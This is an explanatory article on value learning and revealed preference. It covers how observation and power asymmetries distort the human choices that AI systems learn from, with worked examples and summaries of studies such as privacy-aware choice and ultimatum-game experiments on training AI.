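# Inferring Human Preferences from Behavior Shaped by Monitoring and Power Asymmetry

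## Inferring preferences from behavior, and what observation changes

Value learning is the branch of AI research in which a system infers what people want instead of following a list of goals written in advance. Most of the evidence is behavior, such as the routes people drive, the films they watch, and the answer they pick when a chatbot offers two. Economists have inferred preferences from choices since the 1930s, and value learning borrows from their approach. It also inherits an old problem, which is that people often act differently when they believe someone is observing or recording them. This is called an observer effect. If the observer can also reward or punish them, the change can be large enough to reverse what their behavior seems to show.

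Systems also ask people what they want, which is simpler than inferring it from behavior, but people are not very good at answering. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an online experiment, with real incentives, that compared an AI working from people's written instructions with one working from their past choices. The AI working from choices needed only two of them to match people's preferences as often as the AI working from instructions. The main reason was that participants struggled to put their preferences into words. This result is an average, and participants differed widely.

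### Three ways of reading choices

Revealed preference is the inference that a person who chose x when y was available prefers x to y. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and dropping mental states from economics. Scholars still dispute whether choices *are* preferences or only evidence of them. Either way, the inference requires some consistency. A person who picks x when y is available should not pick y from another menu that also offers x. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference.

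People can have good reasons to change their choice between two options when a third is added. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a dinner guest named Erna can have the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing, and she takes nothing. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Her taste for apples is the same in both cases, but she thinks it's impolite to take the last piece of fruit.

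Inverse reinforcement learning extends the inference from single choices to long sequences of choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a score to each action in each situation, and the system searches for the behavior that earns the highest total score over time. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the reverse problem of finding a reward function that would explain observed behavior. A typical algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, computes how someone pursuing that reward would act, compares the result with the recorded behavior, adjusts the candidate and repeats. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of drivers' route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved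 the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the version used to train chatbots. People compare two outputs and say which is better. Developers train a reward model, a network that scores outputs, to reproduce those judgments, and then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score well. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces RLHF to revealed preference theory and criticizes AI researchers for largely adopting the theory's central assumption, that behavior shows what people value, without considering alternatives.

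### The formula they share

Real people are inconsistent in small ways, so a learner needs a rule that connects preferences to choices without demanding perfection. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option rises with the exponential of its utility:

P(x) = exp(β · u(x)) / Σ exp(β · u(y)), where the sum runs over every option y on offer

Here u is how much the person values an option, and β is how reliably she picks what she values more. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best option. With two options, only the gap in utility matters for a given β. At β = 1, she picks each option half the time if the gap is zero, the better option 73 percent of the time if the gap is 1, and the better option 95 percent of the time if the gap is 3.

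The formula is useful mainly because it also works in reverse, so the utility gap between two options can be inferred from how often each is chosen. The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two choice frequencies, divided by β. When choices unfold over time, the gap includes the later rewards that each action leads to. Rawat and Rust point out that economists, who call the formula multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers, who call it softmax, arrived at it separately. It is still commonly used. For example, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models human demonstrations to robots this way.

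Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one formula can model many kinds of human behavior as choices. A person comparing two outputs chooses from a set of two. A person demonstrating a task implicitly chooses from everything she could have demonstrated. A person who switches a robot off chooses that over letting it continue. In each case, the probability of the choice depends on the reward, the set of options, the robot behavior that each option stands for, and β, but the formula has no term for who was watching.

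In their standard forms, revealed preference, inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF all assume that a choice depends on the options and the chooser, and that the observer does not affect it.

Economists interpret the randomness in the formula as circumstances that the chooser can see and the analyst can't, which could include an observer. But the standard model assumes that these hidden influences average out to zero for every option, so the randomness doesn't account for fear of a particular option, which pushes the chooser in the same direction each time.

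A better defence is to redescribe the options, so that "reading this paper" and "reading this paper in front of a policeman" count as different things. Sen (1997) gives a reason to take this seriously in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, where he argues that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) object that classical theory uses only the set of options and the option chosen, although the analyst often knows more about the situation and could use it. Redescribing the options rescues the theory, but it helps a learner only if the data include who was watching, which most logs of behavior don't.

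### Errors of a different kind

Researchers have long known that people's behavior is imperfect evidence of their preferences, and nearly all the corrections they have built deal with mistakes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, allows for a demonstrator who is slightly wrong about the task's goal, or who acts more or less randomly than the system expects.

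Human error is often systematic, so *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) goes beyond treating it as random noise. One of its examples is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that treats each cigarette as a preference plus noise will predict this person's behavior well but get their values wrong. The paper's model allows for false beliefs and for temptation, the tendency to overweight whatever is close at hand. In one test, a simulated agent ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts. The paper's model gave a 59 percent probability that the agent preferred the café and had twice given in to temptation when its path ran past the donut shop.

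People may also still be learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. They prove that what a system can learn depends on how the viewer learns. If the only assumption is that the viewer's average regret fades over time, the system can find the favorite option but not how much the viewer likes the rest, because a viewer who always picks the same film might love it or be indifferent to all of them. If the viewer instead follows the Boltzmann model with steadily improving estimates of each option, the system's average error shrinks toward zero under fairly mild conditions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the problem to become more pressing with personalized AI assistants, which have to infer preferences across many tasks and so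 observe much of their users' behavior.

An observer effect is different because it depends on being watched. The smoker would smoke and the film viewer would sample genres even if they were alone. Someone who hides a preference from an observer may already know what she wants and plan consistently, and hiding may be the correct decision given what the observer can do to her. So there is no bias to correct for, and waiting doesn't help, because her behavior will not move toward her private preference while the observer is present.

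### Why people change, and what power adds

Fear of punishment is the most obvious reason people act differently when observed. They avoid lawful activities, such as reading a particular newspaper or looking up a sensitive subject, because a record of it might hurt them later. Legal scholars call this a chilling effect. Even an unlikely punishment can deter people if it is severe enough, since a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 units of value has the same expected loss as losing 2 units for certain.

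People may also behave strategically, acting partly to change what the observer concludes or does. For example, a loan applicant who knows that the lender looks at phone records may tidy up the records. The applicant need not be afraid to do this and may simply want the loan. Computer scientists study one form of this behavior as strategic classification.

People concerned about their reputation respond to what others will think of them, even when those others make no decisions that affect them. Erna leaves the apple because her host would notice. When social or political pressure leads people to misrepresent their views in public, the economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification.

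The motives overlap in practice. An employee who praises a manager's plan in a recorded meeting may at once fear dismissal, hope for promotion and want to look loyal. Telling these motives apart matters mainly because they need different remedies. A promise of no punishment might ease the fear, but it would not affect the hope of promotion.

None of these motives requires a powerful observer, as Erna's host has no power over her, but power makes them stronger. A power asymmetry is a relation in which the observer controls outcomes the observed person cares about, and that person can neither watch the observer in return nor leave easily. An observer who controls those outcomes can punish more severely. A person who can't watch the observer doesn't know when the observer is looking or what happens to the record, so it is prudent to act as if someone is always looking.

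How hard it is to leave matters most for strategic behavior. Someone who dislikes how one shop's website profiles her can go to another shop. But someone who needs a work permit has to deal with a single office, and if its decision depends on her behavior, her behavior is all she can change. Reputation works similarly. A stranger's low opinion does little harm, but the low opinion of the only employer in town does a lot, is hard to escape, and may influence what the neighbors think.

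### The two newspapers

Suppose a reader chooses each morning between a dissident newspaper and a neutral one. She values the dissident paper 1 unit more, but she expects to lose 2 units if someone sees her reading it. Her choices follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

Alone, she acts on a gap of +1 and picks the dissident paper 73 percent of the time. When someone is watching, the gap is 1 − 2 = −1, and she picks it 27 percent of the time. Suppose a naive learner, one that treats observed behavior as if nobody had been watching, receives data only from the watched mornings. It estimates her preference as the logarithm of 27/73, or about −1, which has the right magnitude but the wrong sign.

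More data narrows the learner's confidence interval around the wrong value. After 100 watched mornings, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about −1.4 to −0.6. After 10,000, it runs from −1.04 to −0.96. The true value, +1, is outside both intervals, and it is much further outside the second relative to the margin of error.

How badly the estimate fails depends on what the reader stands to lose:

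| Expected cost if someone sees her | How often she picks the dissident paper | Gap a naive learner infers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73% | +1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | +0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 27% | −1 |
| 4 | 5% | −3 |

When the observer has little power over the reader, her choices are weaker evidence of her preference, but the learner still ranks the papers correctly. Once the expected penalty exceeds 1, the learner reverses the ranking. Each further increase in the observer's power makes the reader look more sincerely attached to the neutral paper.

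Allowing for noise doesn't help either. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows in a short derivation that a person who is more or less random than the system assumes looks just like a person with a rescaled reward. Rescaling can turn −1 into −0.5 or −2, but not into +1. A less random reader is also worse evidence. At β = 3, she picks the dissident paper 95 percent of the time when alone and 5 percent of the time when watched.

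The learner does correctly predict that she will pick the dissident paper on 27 percent of watched mornings, so a test on fresh data from the same setting would reveal no error. Rawat and Rust describe the general problem: an estimated reward can reproduce behavior perfectly and still differ from the true one, and the difference may appear only when the environment changes.

The reader does prefer the neutral paper while somebody is watching, so a strict follower of Samuelson could say that the estimate contains no error. The estimate is enough to predict what she will read on mornings when she is watched, but it fails when used to choose articles for her to read at home or to tell a publisher what the public wants.

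The 73 percent figure exposes the mistake, but a learner in the field seldom has that number. It is an unobserved benchmark, meaning evidence of how the same or similar people behave when nobody is watching them or when they have nothing at stake. Without one, the choices made on watched mornings fit a reader who likes the dissident paper but is afraid just as well as a reader who dislikes it and is not afraid. It is far from obvious that any further choices could distinguish the two.

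## What can be learned from a chooser who values privacy

To find out whether the watched reader dislikes the dissident paper or is only afraid, the observer could offer her three papers instead of two, or swap one paper for another, and look for a pattern that only fear would produce. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) proved in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* that this method does not work in general. If the observer assumes only that people have a settled ranking of the options and prefer to reveal less about it, any set of choices fits any ranking.

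The ranking is not identifiable in the statistical sense. Several rankings fit the data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind would not rule any of them out.

### Ranking options together with what they reveal

The paper's chooser, Alice, picks among political blogs and knows that an observer records her choices. In standard revealed preference theory, she would rank the blogs. Here she ranks pairs (x, B), where x is the blog she reads and B is the set of comparisons that her choice reveals. If she picks b from a menu of a, b and c, then B contains "b over a" and "b over c". She expects the observer to take her choice at face value, so she picks b only if she would rather read b and appear to prefer it than read a and appear to prefer that.

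Valuing privacy explains some choices that look irrational. In a lecture of the same title, Cummings (2014) imagines that Alice distrusts new technology and prefers a disposable camera to a simple digital one, and the simple digital one to a professional one. Offered the first two, she takes the disposable. When the shop adds the professional camera, she switches to the simple digital one, because she'd be embarrassed to be seen passing over a professional camera for a disposable. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, although her taste in cameras hasn't changed.

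Cummings and her coauthors then add assumptions that might make Alice more predictable. Her privacy preferences are *monotone* if, for any given object, she prefers to reveal less. That is, she prefers (x, B) to (x, B′) whenever B′ contains everything in B and something more. Her preferences are *separable* if they are monotone and her ranking of the objects doesn't depend on what she reveals, so that if she prefers (x, B) to (y, B) for one set B, she does so for every set. Alice then has a ranking of the blogs themselves, which the observer wants to learn and which she would follow if her choice had no effect on what the observer learned.

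Proposition 1 in the paper states that some monotone privacy preference fits any set of choices, so no behavior could show that Alice is irrational or that she would rather reveal more. Proposition 2 makes the much stronger claim that, for any set of choices and any ranking of the objects, some separable privacy preference has exactly that ranking and produces exactly those choices. Alice therefore always has what the paper calls an "alibi", even if the observer designs the menus to extract as much information as possible.

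### Why any choices fit any ranking

The proof checks whether the requirements on Alice's preferences can contradict one another. Each pair (x, B) is a dot, and an arrow runs from one dot to another whenever Alice must prefer the first. The arrows come from Alice's choices, monotonicity, and whatever ranking of the blogs the observer has guessed. By Szpilrajn's lemma, a standard result, they can be extended to a complete ranking as long as no chain of arrows leads back to its start.

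A monotonicity arrow leads to a dot with more comparisons in B. The other arrows leave the number of comparisons unchanged, since every pick from a menu of three reveals two comparisons, whichever blog is picked. No loop can contain a monotonicity arrow, because no arrow lowers that number. The guessed ranking can't produce a loop by itself either, because a ranking has no cycles.

The remaining possible loops involve Alice's choices. Suppose she picks b from {a, b}. This creates an arrow from "read b, appear to prefer b to a" to the pair she turned down, "read a, appear to prefer a to b". No choice arrow leaves that second pair, because Alice would have to pick a from the same menu to create one. The guessed ranking may add an arrow from it, but that arrow has to hold B fixed, so it leads to "read b, appear to prefer a to b". No menu offers that pair, so no choice arrow leaves it either,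 and the chain never returns to its start.

Alice's ranking of the blogs describes what she would choose if the blog changed and the revelation didn't. The observer never sees that choice, because the two change together in every menu. Monotonicity doesn't help, because it only compares a set of revelations with a larger set that contains it, and "a over b" reveals as much as "b over a".

### A penalty for each comparison

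Cummings and colleagues respond with a more specific model. In an *additive* privacy preference, Alice gets utility u(x) from the blog she reads and pays a penalty v(x, y) for each comparison "x over y" that her choice reveals. Neither u nor v can be negative. From a menu A, she picks the x with the highest score:

score of x = u(x) − Σ v(x, y), where the sum runs over every other option y in A

Suppose Alice's utilities for blogs a, b and c are 3, 2 and 1, and she loses 1.2 units of utility for each comparison that shows her preferring a. She loses no utility from other comparisons.

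| Menu | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Alice picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a, b, c} | 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 | 2 | 1 | b |
| {a, b} | 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 | 2 | not offered | b |
| {a, c} | 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 | not offered | 1 | a |

A naive learner concludes that Alice likes b best, then a, then c. This ranking is wrong, but her choices satisfy the weak axiom, so unlike the camera buyer's, they give the learner no sign of the error. A system that used the ranking to suggest something for Alice to read in private would suggest b.

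The additive model rules out some behavior. Suppose Alice picks z over x, but switches to x when y is added to the menu. The only change is that picking z now also reveals "z over y", while picking x reveals "x over y". The first revelation must therefore carry the larger penalty, so v(z, y) > v(x, y). If adding y also makes her switch from x to w in one menu and from w to z in another, then v(x, y) > v(w, y) and v(w, y) > v(z, y). The three inequalities form a circle, so no penalties could produce these choices.

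The full test uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Each time Alice picks one option over another, the observer records an inequality in which the first has the higher score. Her choices fit the model if and only if some values of u and v satisfy all the inequalities. An observer who has seen Alice choose from every possible menu drawn from 20 blogs has about 9.4 million inequalities. Cummings and colleagues suggest that checking for circles like the one above may be more practical, although choices without such circles can still fail the full test.

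Passing the test doesn't reveal what Alice likes. Her three choices also fit a reader with no privacy concern, whose utilities for a, b and c are 2, 3 and 1. They even fit a reader who likes c best, with utilities of 1, 2 and 3 and a single penalty of 2.5 for appearing to prefer c to a.

Observing choices from more menus can't determine a reader's utilities in the additive model. Suppose her utility for c rises by 2, and her penalty for appearing to prefer any other blog to c falls by 2. On a menu that includes c, the score of c rises by 2 because she likes it more, and every other score rises by 2 because the penalty for passing over c is smaller. Scores on menus without c don't change, so she makes the same choices as before. (Adding the same amount to every penalty beforehand can keep them from becoming negative, and lowers all the scores on a given menu equally.) Repeating this for each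 blog, with suitable amounts, can turn any utilities into any others. Noisy choices don't help either, because choice probabilities in the Boltzmann model depend only on the differences between scores.

Liking a blog and being ashamed to be seen rejecting it have the same effect on behavior. The utilities in a fitted additive model therefore reveal preferences over objects only if the observer knows something about the penalties, so Cummings is too optimistic when she tells her students that fitting the model is enough. If the observer knows that only choices favoring *a* carry a penalty, he can trust Alice's choice of *a* over *c*, because she made it despite the penalty. He still can't tell whether she prefers *a* to *b*.

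### An observer who expects the disguise

So far, Alice has believed that the observer takes her choices at face value. She might instead suspect that he knows about her privacy concern. Then avoiding blog a could itself give her away, because he may infer that she is hiding something.

Cummings and colleagues handle this with levels of reasoning. At level 0, Alice ignores the observer. At level 1, she cares about what a naive observer would infer about the blogs she likes. At level 2, she believes the observer expects level 1 behavior, so she also cares about what he infers about her wish for privacy, and so on. They prove that Proposition 2 holds at every level above 0.

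The levels describe what Alice believes about the observer. Even if he has read the proof, he can't rule out any ranking. The paper also gives a reason for Alice to stop at level 2. Level 1 behavior can violate the axioms of revealed preference, as the camera buyer's did, and so reveal that she is privacy-aware. But by Proposition 1, nothing she does could prove that she isn't at level 1, so thinking beyond level 2 wouldn't hide her any better.

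In these results, "nothing can be learned" means that the choices exclude no ranking. Some explanations may still be more plausible than others. An observer who already has reason to think that few people mind being seen with blog b can make a good guess, but that reason has to come from something other than Alice's watched choices.

### When the chooser may also be irrational

Alice is perfectly rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies the case where the learner can't assume that. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and includes all her biases. The learner sees only the behavior, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

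Any reward function fits any behavior, because a planner that ignores the reward can produce the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this proof is trivial, but it has practical consequences. Whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits her behavior makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. Watching her in many different environments doesn't necessarily help either, although it can resolve some of the ambiguity about a person who always acts optimally.

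Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual response to such results, fails too. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. Another is that every action she takes is exactly what she wants at that moment. And for any sensible account of her, there is one of about the same complexity in which she wants the opposite and is bad at getting it, since reversing both her preferences and her planning adds almost nothing to the description. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account people would find sensible is more complex than degenerate ones like the first two, and they support this with evidence about how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what counts as rational.

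In the three-blog example, a learner that favored simpler explanations would settle on the wrong one. Three utilities are enough to explain Alice's choices if she has no concern for privacy, but the true explanation also includes a privacy penalty.

The two impossibility results have different sources. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, so any reward is possible too. Cummings and her coauthors keep Alice rational and give her orderly preferences, but the observer still fails to infer them. Armstrong and Mindermann's solution applies to both results. They point out that people judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they didn't derive from behavior, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One that would help with Alice is that hardly anybody is afraid to be seen reading the neutral newspaper.

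### Changing what the choice reveals

The observer can learn more about Alice's ranking of the blogs by changing how much her choice reveals, but not by offering her new menus. Under separability, Alice chooses according to that ranking when her choice reveals nothing, so one truly private choice from each pair would be enough to recover the whole ranking. But the observer needs to see a choice that Alice believes nobody can see. Cummings and colleagues suggest that this is one reason companies and intelligence agencies prefer not to discuss their monitoring. An honest observer would have to limit the information he receives and convince Alice that he has done so.

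Comparing watched people with unwatched ones can be informative even when each person makes only one choice. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) develops a method for inferring preferences from choices that depend on a feature of the situation that shouldn't matter, such as which option is the default. In its running example, 40 percent of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 percent do when they have to opt out. If defaults only move people toward the default option, then the 40 percent who opt in would share their data under either policy, and the 35 percent who opt out would refuse under either. Among these consistent customers, 40 out of 75, or 53 percent, prefer to share. The other 25 percent of customers follow the default and their preferences are unknown, so between 40 and 65 percent of all customers prefer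 to share.

The same reasoning works for observation if researchers decide at random who is watched, and if being watched pushes everyone in the same direction. Someone who reads the dissident paper in front of a policeman presumably likes it. But the method also treats people who choose the neutral paper in both conditions as sincere. Some of them may not believe the promise of privacy, and researchers couldn't use the data to distinguish them from those who prefer the neutral paper. The people who change their behavior may also differ from those who don't. When Goldin and Reck applied their method to pension enrollment, the employees who were more sensitive to the default were more likely to prefer enrolling.

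Whether being watched pushes everyone's behavior in the same direction depends on their motive. *Perception Games and Privacy* (2014) models people who want others to learn nothing about them, whereas in most economic models of social image, everyone wants to resemble the same ideal type. An observer who knows that everyone wants to look loyal can distrust the choices that look loyal, but if people want to be hard to read, a supporter of the government may avoid the official newspaper while a dissident avoids the banned one.

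*Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2018) characterizes which models of behavior allow an analyst to deduce preferences from choices made under different frames. Variation in frames helps only if the analyst also has some account of how people respond to it.

### Interventions that separate preference from bias

A learner can also create the variation it needs. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study this for a user whose perception of outcomes is biased. The user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown chance of success, and learns from the results. An AI sees the picks but not the results.

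If the user notices 75 percent of real successes and mistakes 15 percent of failures for successes, an option that succeeds 60 percent of the time seems to succeed 51 percent of the time, because 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.51. The user therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased person for whom the option does succeed 51 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish the two from their choices, however many choices they make. In their simulations, trained classifiers guessed correctly about half the time, no better than chance, even when the bias was severe enough to reverse the order of the options.

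The AI could then interfere by making an option fail on purpose. An unbiased user soon gives up on that option. A user with strong confirmation bias, who explains away failures of an option she already believes in, keeps choosing it. In simulations, reliably separating the two types took about 16 forced failures when the AI dictated the picks and 27 rounds when the user chose freely.

The intervention doesn't work on every bias. If a user misses some successes but always recognizes a failure, she sees the forced failures just as an unbiased user would, so they reveal nothing about her. Biechy and colleagues also leave open whether watching alone could detect confirmation bias, since their impossibility proof covers only the simpler, fixed kind of misperception. They haven't tested the method on people, and they warn that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away and that nobody should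 fabricate outcomes.

Another obstacle arises if the user is someone like Alice, who would treat the test as one more occasion on which the observer is learning about her. The simulated user doesn't know that she is being tested and wouldn't care. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) makes a related point about agents that respond to each other. Watching an agent against one fixed opponent reveals only its preferences in that interaction, and rewards that look identical there can lead to very different responses to a new opponent. The paper's method chooses new interactions that reveal these differences. For a watched person, the observer is in effect the fixed opponent, so the informative experiments are those that change the observer's conduct, for example by giving up the power to punish.

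### When the fear has a known limit

Proposition 2 allows privacy concerns of any size. If the observer knows that they are small, he can learn a good deal. Say that no penalty in Alice's additive model exceeds 1.2 units, and that Alice turns down blog a even when it comes with a payment worth 2 units to her. The penalty can explain at most 1.2 of what she gave up, so she must like b better by at least 0.8. (This assumes that refusing the money reveals nothing further about her.)

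The same method applies to the reader of the two newspapers. The choices she makes while watched imply a gap of −1 between the dissident paper and the neutral one. If the expected harm from being seen with the dissident paper is between 0 and 0.5, her true gap is between −1 and −0.5, so she prefers the neutral paper. If the expected harm could be as high as 2, her true gap could be anywhere from −1 to +1, so we can't tell which paper she prefers.

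The source of such a limit depends on why people want privacy. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* distinguishes a dislike of being tracked from a wish to avoid the consequences. People find it creepy when a smart thermostat follows their movements at home, even if they have nothing to hide. Risky drivers, by contrast, may refuse an insurer's tracking device because it would reveal how they drive. The driver's motive is limited by how much the insurer can add to her premium, but nothing comparable limits the dislike of being tracked. When the observer is a state that can imprison people, the possible consequences are so severe that the limit they set hardly constrains the estimate.

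### Evidence from outside the watched choices

A learner might instead study people whose preferences it already knows. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model on examples of behavior paired with the rewards behind it, so that it learns to infer rewards from behavior without any theory of how people act. The behavior can be clumsy, or even a gesture meant only to communicate. With enough examples, the method becomes as accurate as the behavior allows, and it scored near the maximum on an existing benchmark of flawed behavior.

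This gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the known rewards supply information that behavior alone can't. But the relationship between rewards and behavior has to be the same in training and in use. For watched people, that means the training examples must come from people who faced the same observer and had as much to lose. Volunteers who tell a university researcher which newspaper they really like, and then choose one in the researcher's presence, would teach the model very little about readers who are afraid of the police.

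Outside evidence about a population can also be useful, but it has a limit when applied to one person. Suppose anonymous sales figures show that half of all readers prefer blog a and half prefer b, and that 40 percent of those who prefer a hide it by always choosing b when watched. An observer who sees Alice pick b should put the probability that she secretly prefers a at 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29 percent. If the readers who hide their preference perfectly imitate those who sincerely prefer b, watching Alice for a year will not change that probability.

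## Bargaining games played to train an AI

A randomized experiment can provide evidence from outside the watched choices. Researchers tell some people that an AI will learn from what they do, tell others nothing, and compare the two groups. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) ran two such experiments at Washington University in St. Louis for *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. People who were told an AI would learn from them changed their behavior, even though the AI had almost no power over them.

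### The game and the money at stake

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30 percent of the total.

Treiman and her coauthors had every participant play 24 rounds as the responder, with $10 to split and offers from $1 to $6, of which they counted $1 to $3 as unfair. The proposer was supposedly an AI in half the rounds and another person, shown only as a silhouette, in the other half. The researchers told the training group beforehand that an AI would learn from their choices and that they would meet it in a follow-up session. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them in every round. The control group saw no icon and heard nothing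 about training.

The researchers paid each player a fixed fee plus 5 percent of what she earned in one randomly chosen round. Turning down a $3 offer cost her 15 cents if that round was chosen. A player who rejected all 12 unfair offers gave up about 5 cents on average.

### More rejections, even for someone else's benefit

The training group rejected more unfair offers than the control group, but the two groups treated fair offers alike. Participants in the training group may have rejected unfair offers to teach the AI to offer them more later. The follow-up session paid 15 percent instead of 5, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $3 would earn them an extra 30 cents in the round that counted.

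The second experiment therefore added a group who trained an AI that only other participants would face. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the players who expected to face the AI they trained.

| Experiment | Who would face the trained AI | Players in training group | Players in control group | Extra rejections of unfair offers, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
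| 1 | The player | 110 | 103 | about 0.4 |
| 2 | The player | 127 | 101 | about 0.6 |
| 2 | Other participants | 107 | 101 | about 0.7 |

Treiman and colleagues plot the acceptance rates instead of listing them, so the figures in the last column are converted from their test statistics. In the second experiment, both training groups also rejected more $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair.

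Players might still have been trading favors, training an AI for strangers in the hope that strangers were doing the same for them. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes another version in which the researchers told players that nobody in the study would meet the AI, and the results were similar. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, and players became more likely to reject unfair offers in every one. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

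The webcam icon may have made the training group feel watched. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the researchers removed the icon in one experiment and players still gave up money. The researchers also recorded every choice in both groups, and participants presumably knew this. The control group therefore shows how people behave when researchers record their choices but they are not training an AI, rather than how they behave unobserved.

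Treiman's players responded to how their choices would be used, but whether the proposer was a person or an AI made no measurable difference. Most earlier laboratory studies had found that people tolerate more unfairness from a computer. Treiman and colleagues suspect their result differed because an anonymous silhouette provokes less anger than a person sitting across the table. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) reports a tiny difference in the opposite direction, with players' minimum acceptable offer averaging 4.17 from an AI and 4.12 from a human.

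Fear doesn't explain this, because the trained AI could at worst offer a player a bad split of a sum worth cents, and it could do nothing to the groups of players who would never meet it. Money doesn't explain it either, at least in those groups. A wish to please the researchers might explain some of it, because players who see a reminder in every round may think they are supposed to do something about the training.

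### After the training ended

The researchers also invited players back for a second session, two or three days later by GovTech's account, and told them no AI would learn from their choices this time. Players who had trained an AI in the first session, which took only about five minutes, kept up their changed behavior. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new way of playing had become a habit.

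This undermines an obvious way to correct for the observer effect. A learner could record a person while she knows it is learning from her, record her again after telling her it has stopped, and treat the difference as the effect. Suppose a player would reject 50 percent of unfair offers if nobody had ever mentioned training, but rejects 65 percent while training the AI and 62 percent afterwards. The learner would estimate the effect at 3 percentage points when it is really 15. If the habit persisted in full, the learner would find no effect and become more confident that she normally rejects 65 percent.

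Goldin and Reck's method for choices that depend on framing has the same weakness if each person chooses in both conditions, one after the other. The method counts a choice as a preference when a person makes it in both conditions, so a player who acquired the habit in the first session and kept it in the second would appear to prefer it.

Recording people before anyone mentions training would avoid the problem, but only for those who haven't already picked up the habit elsewhere. People who have spent years using chatbots and recommendation feeds may already have it. It is safer to compare them with a randomly chosen group of other people who were never told about the training.

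The persistence could also have explanations other than habit. Some players may not have believed that the training was over, and others may have come to care more about fairness. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* describes an ultimatum game in which participants decide for themselves, then on behalf of another person whose feedback reveals a dislike of unequal splits, and then for themselves again. The paper reports that people can learn this dislike from someone else. If training an AI has a similar effect, the choices in the second session reflect what the players now want, and a correction that restored their old choices would misrepresent their current preferences.

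### Who reads the notice

It was obvious to Treiman's players that they were training an AI, but users of ordinary products usually learn this from a consent form, if at all. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let players choose whether to take part in training and whether to read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it played much like people who didn't know about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, people spent no more time on a detailed notice than on a brief one, and the two notices changed their behavior about equally.

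The readers chose to read, so they may have already cared more about fairness. Either way, the data combine two groups that behave differently. If a fifth of users read the notice and reject 70 percent of unfair offers, and everyone else rejects 50 percent, the combined rejection rate is 54 percent, which describes neither group. A record of who opened the notice would let the learner analyze them separately. The finding also suggests that the shift in everyday product data is smaller than in the earlier experiments, because most people skip the notice.

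### Teaching or reflex

It's unclear whether the players were trying to teach the AI anything. The researchers didn't ask about their motives. Kool told WashU that the players might not have been thinking about future consequences and could have been "taking the easy way out". Telling players about the training may just have brought out an existing urge to punish stinginess.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tried to separate calculation from intuition by changing the AI's role. The AI was learning to be a responder, and either the players or other participants would later make proposals to it. A player who expected to face the AI and wanted money should accept every low offer, because she would earn money now and teach the AI to accept low offers from her later. In three experiments, players still rejected unfair offers, which Treiman and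 colleagues take as a sign that they relied on intuition.

The result is good evidence that people were not calculating how to make more money. It is weaker evidence that they were not trying to teach the AI, because someone who wants AI systems to stand up to unfair proposals would also reject such proposals.

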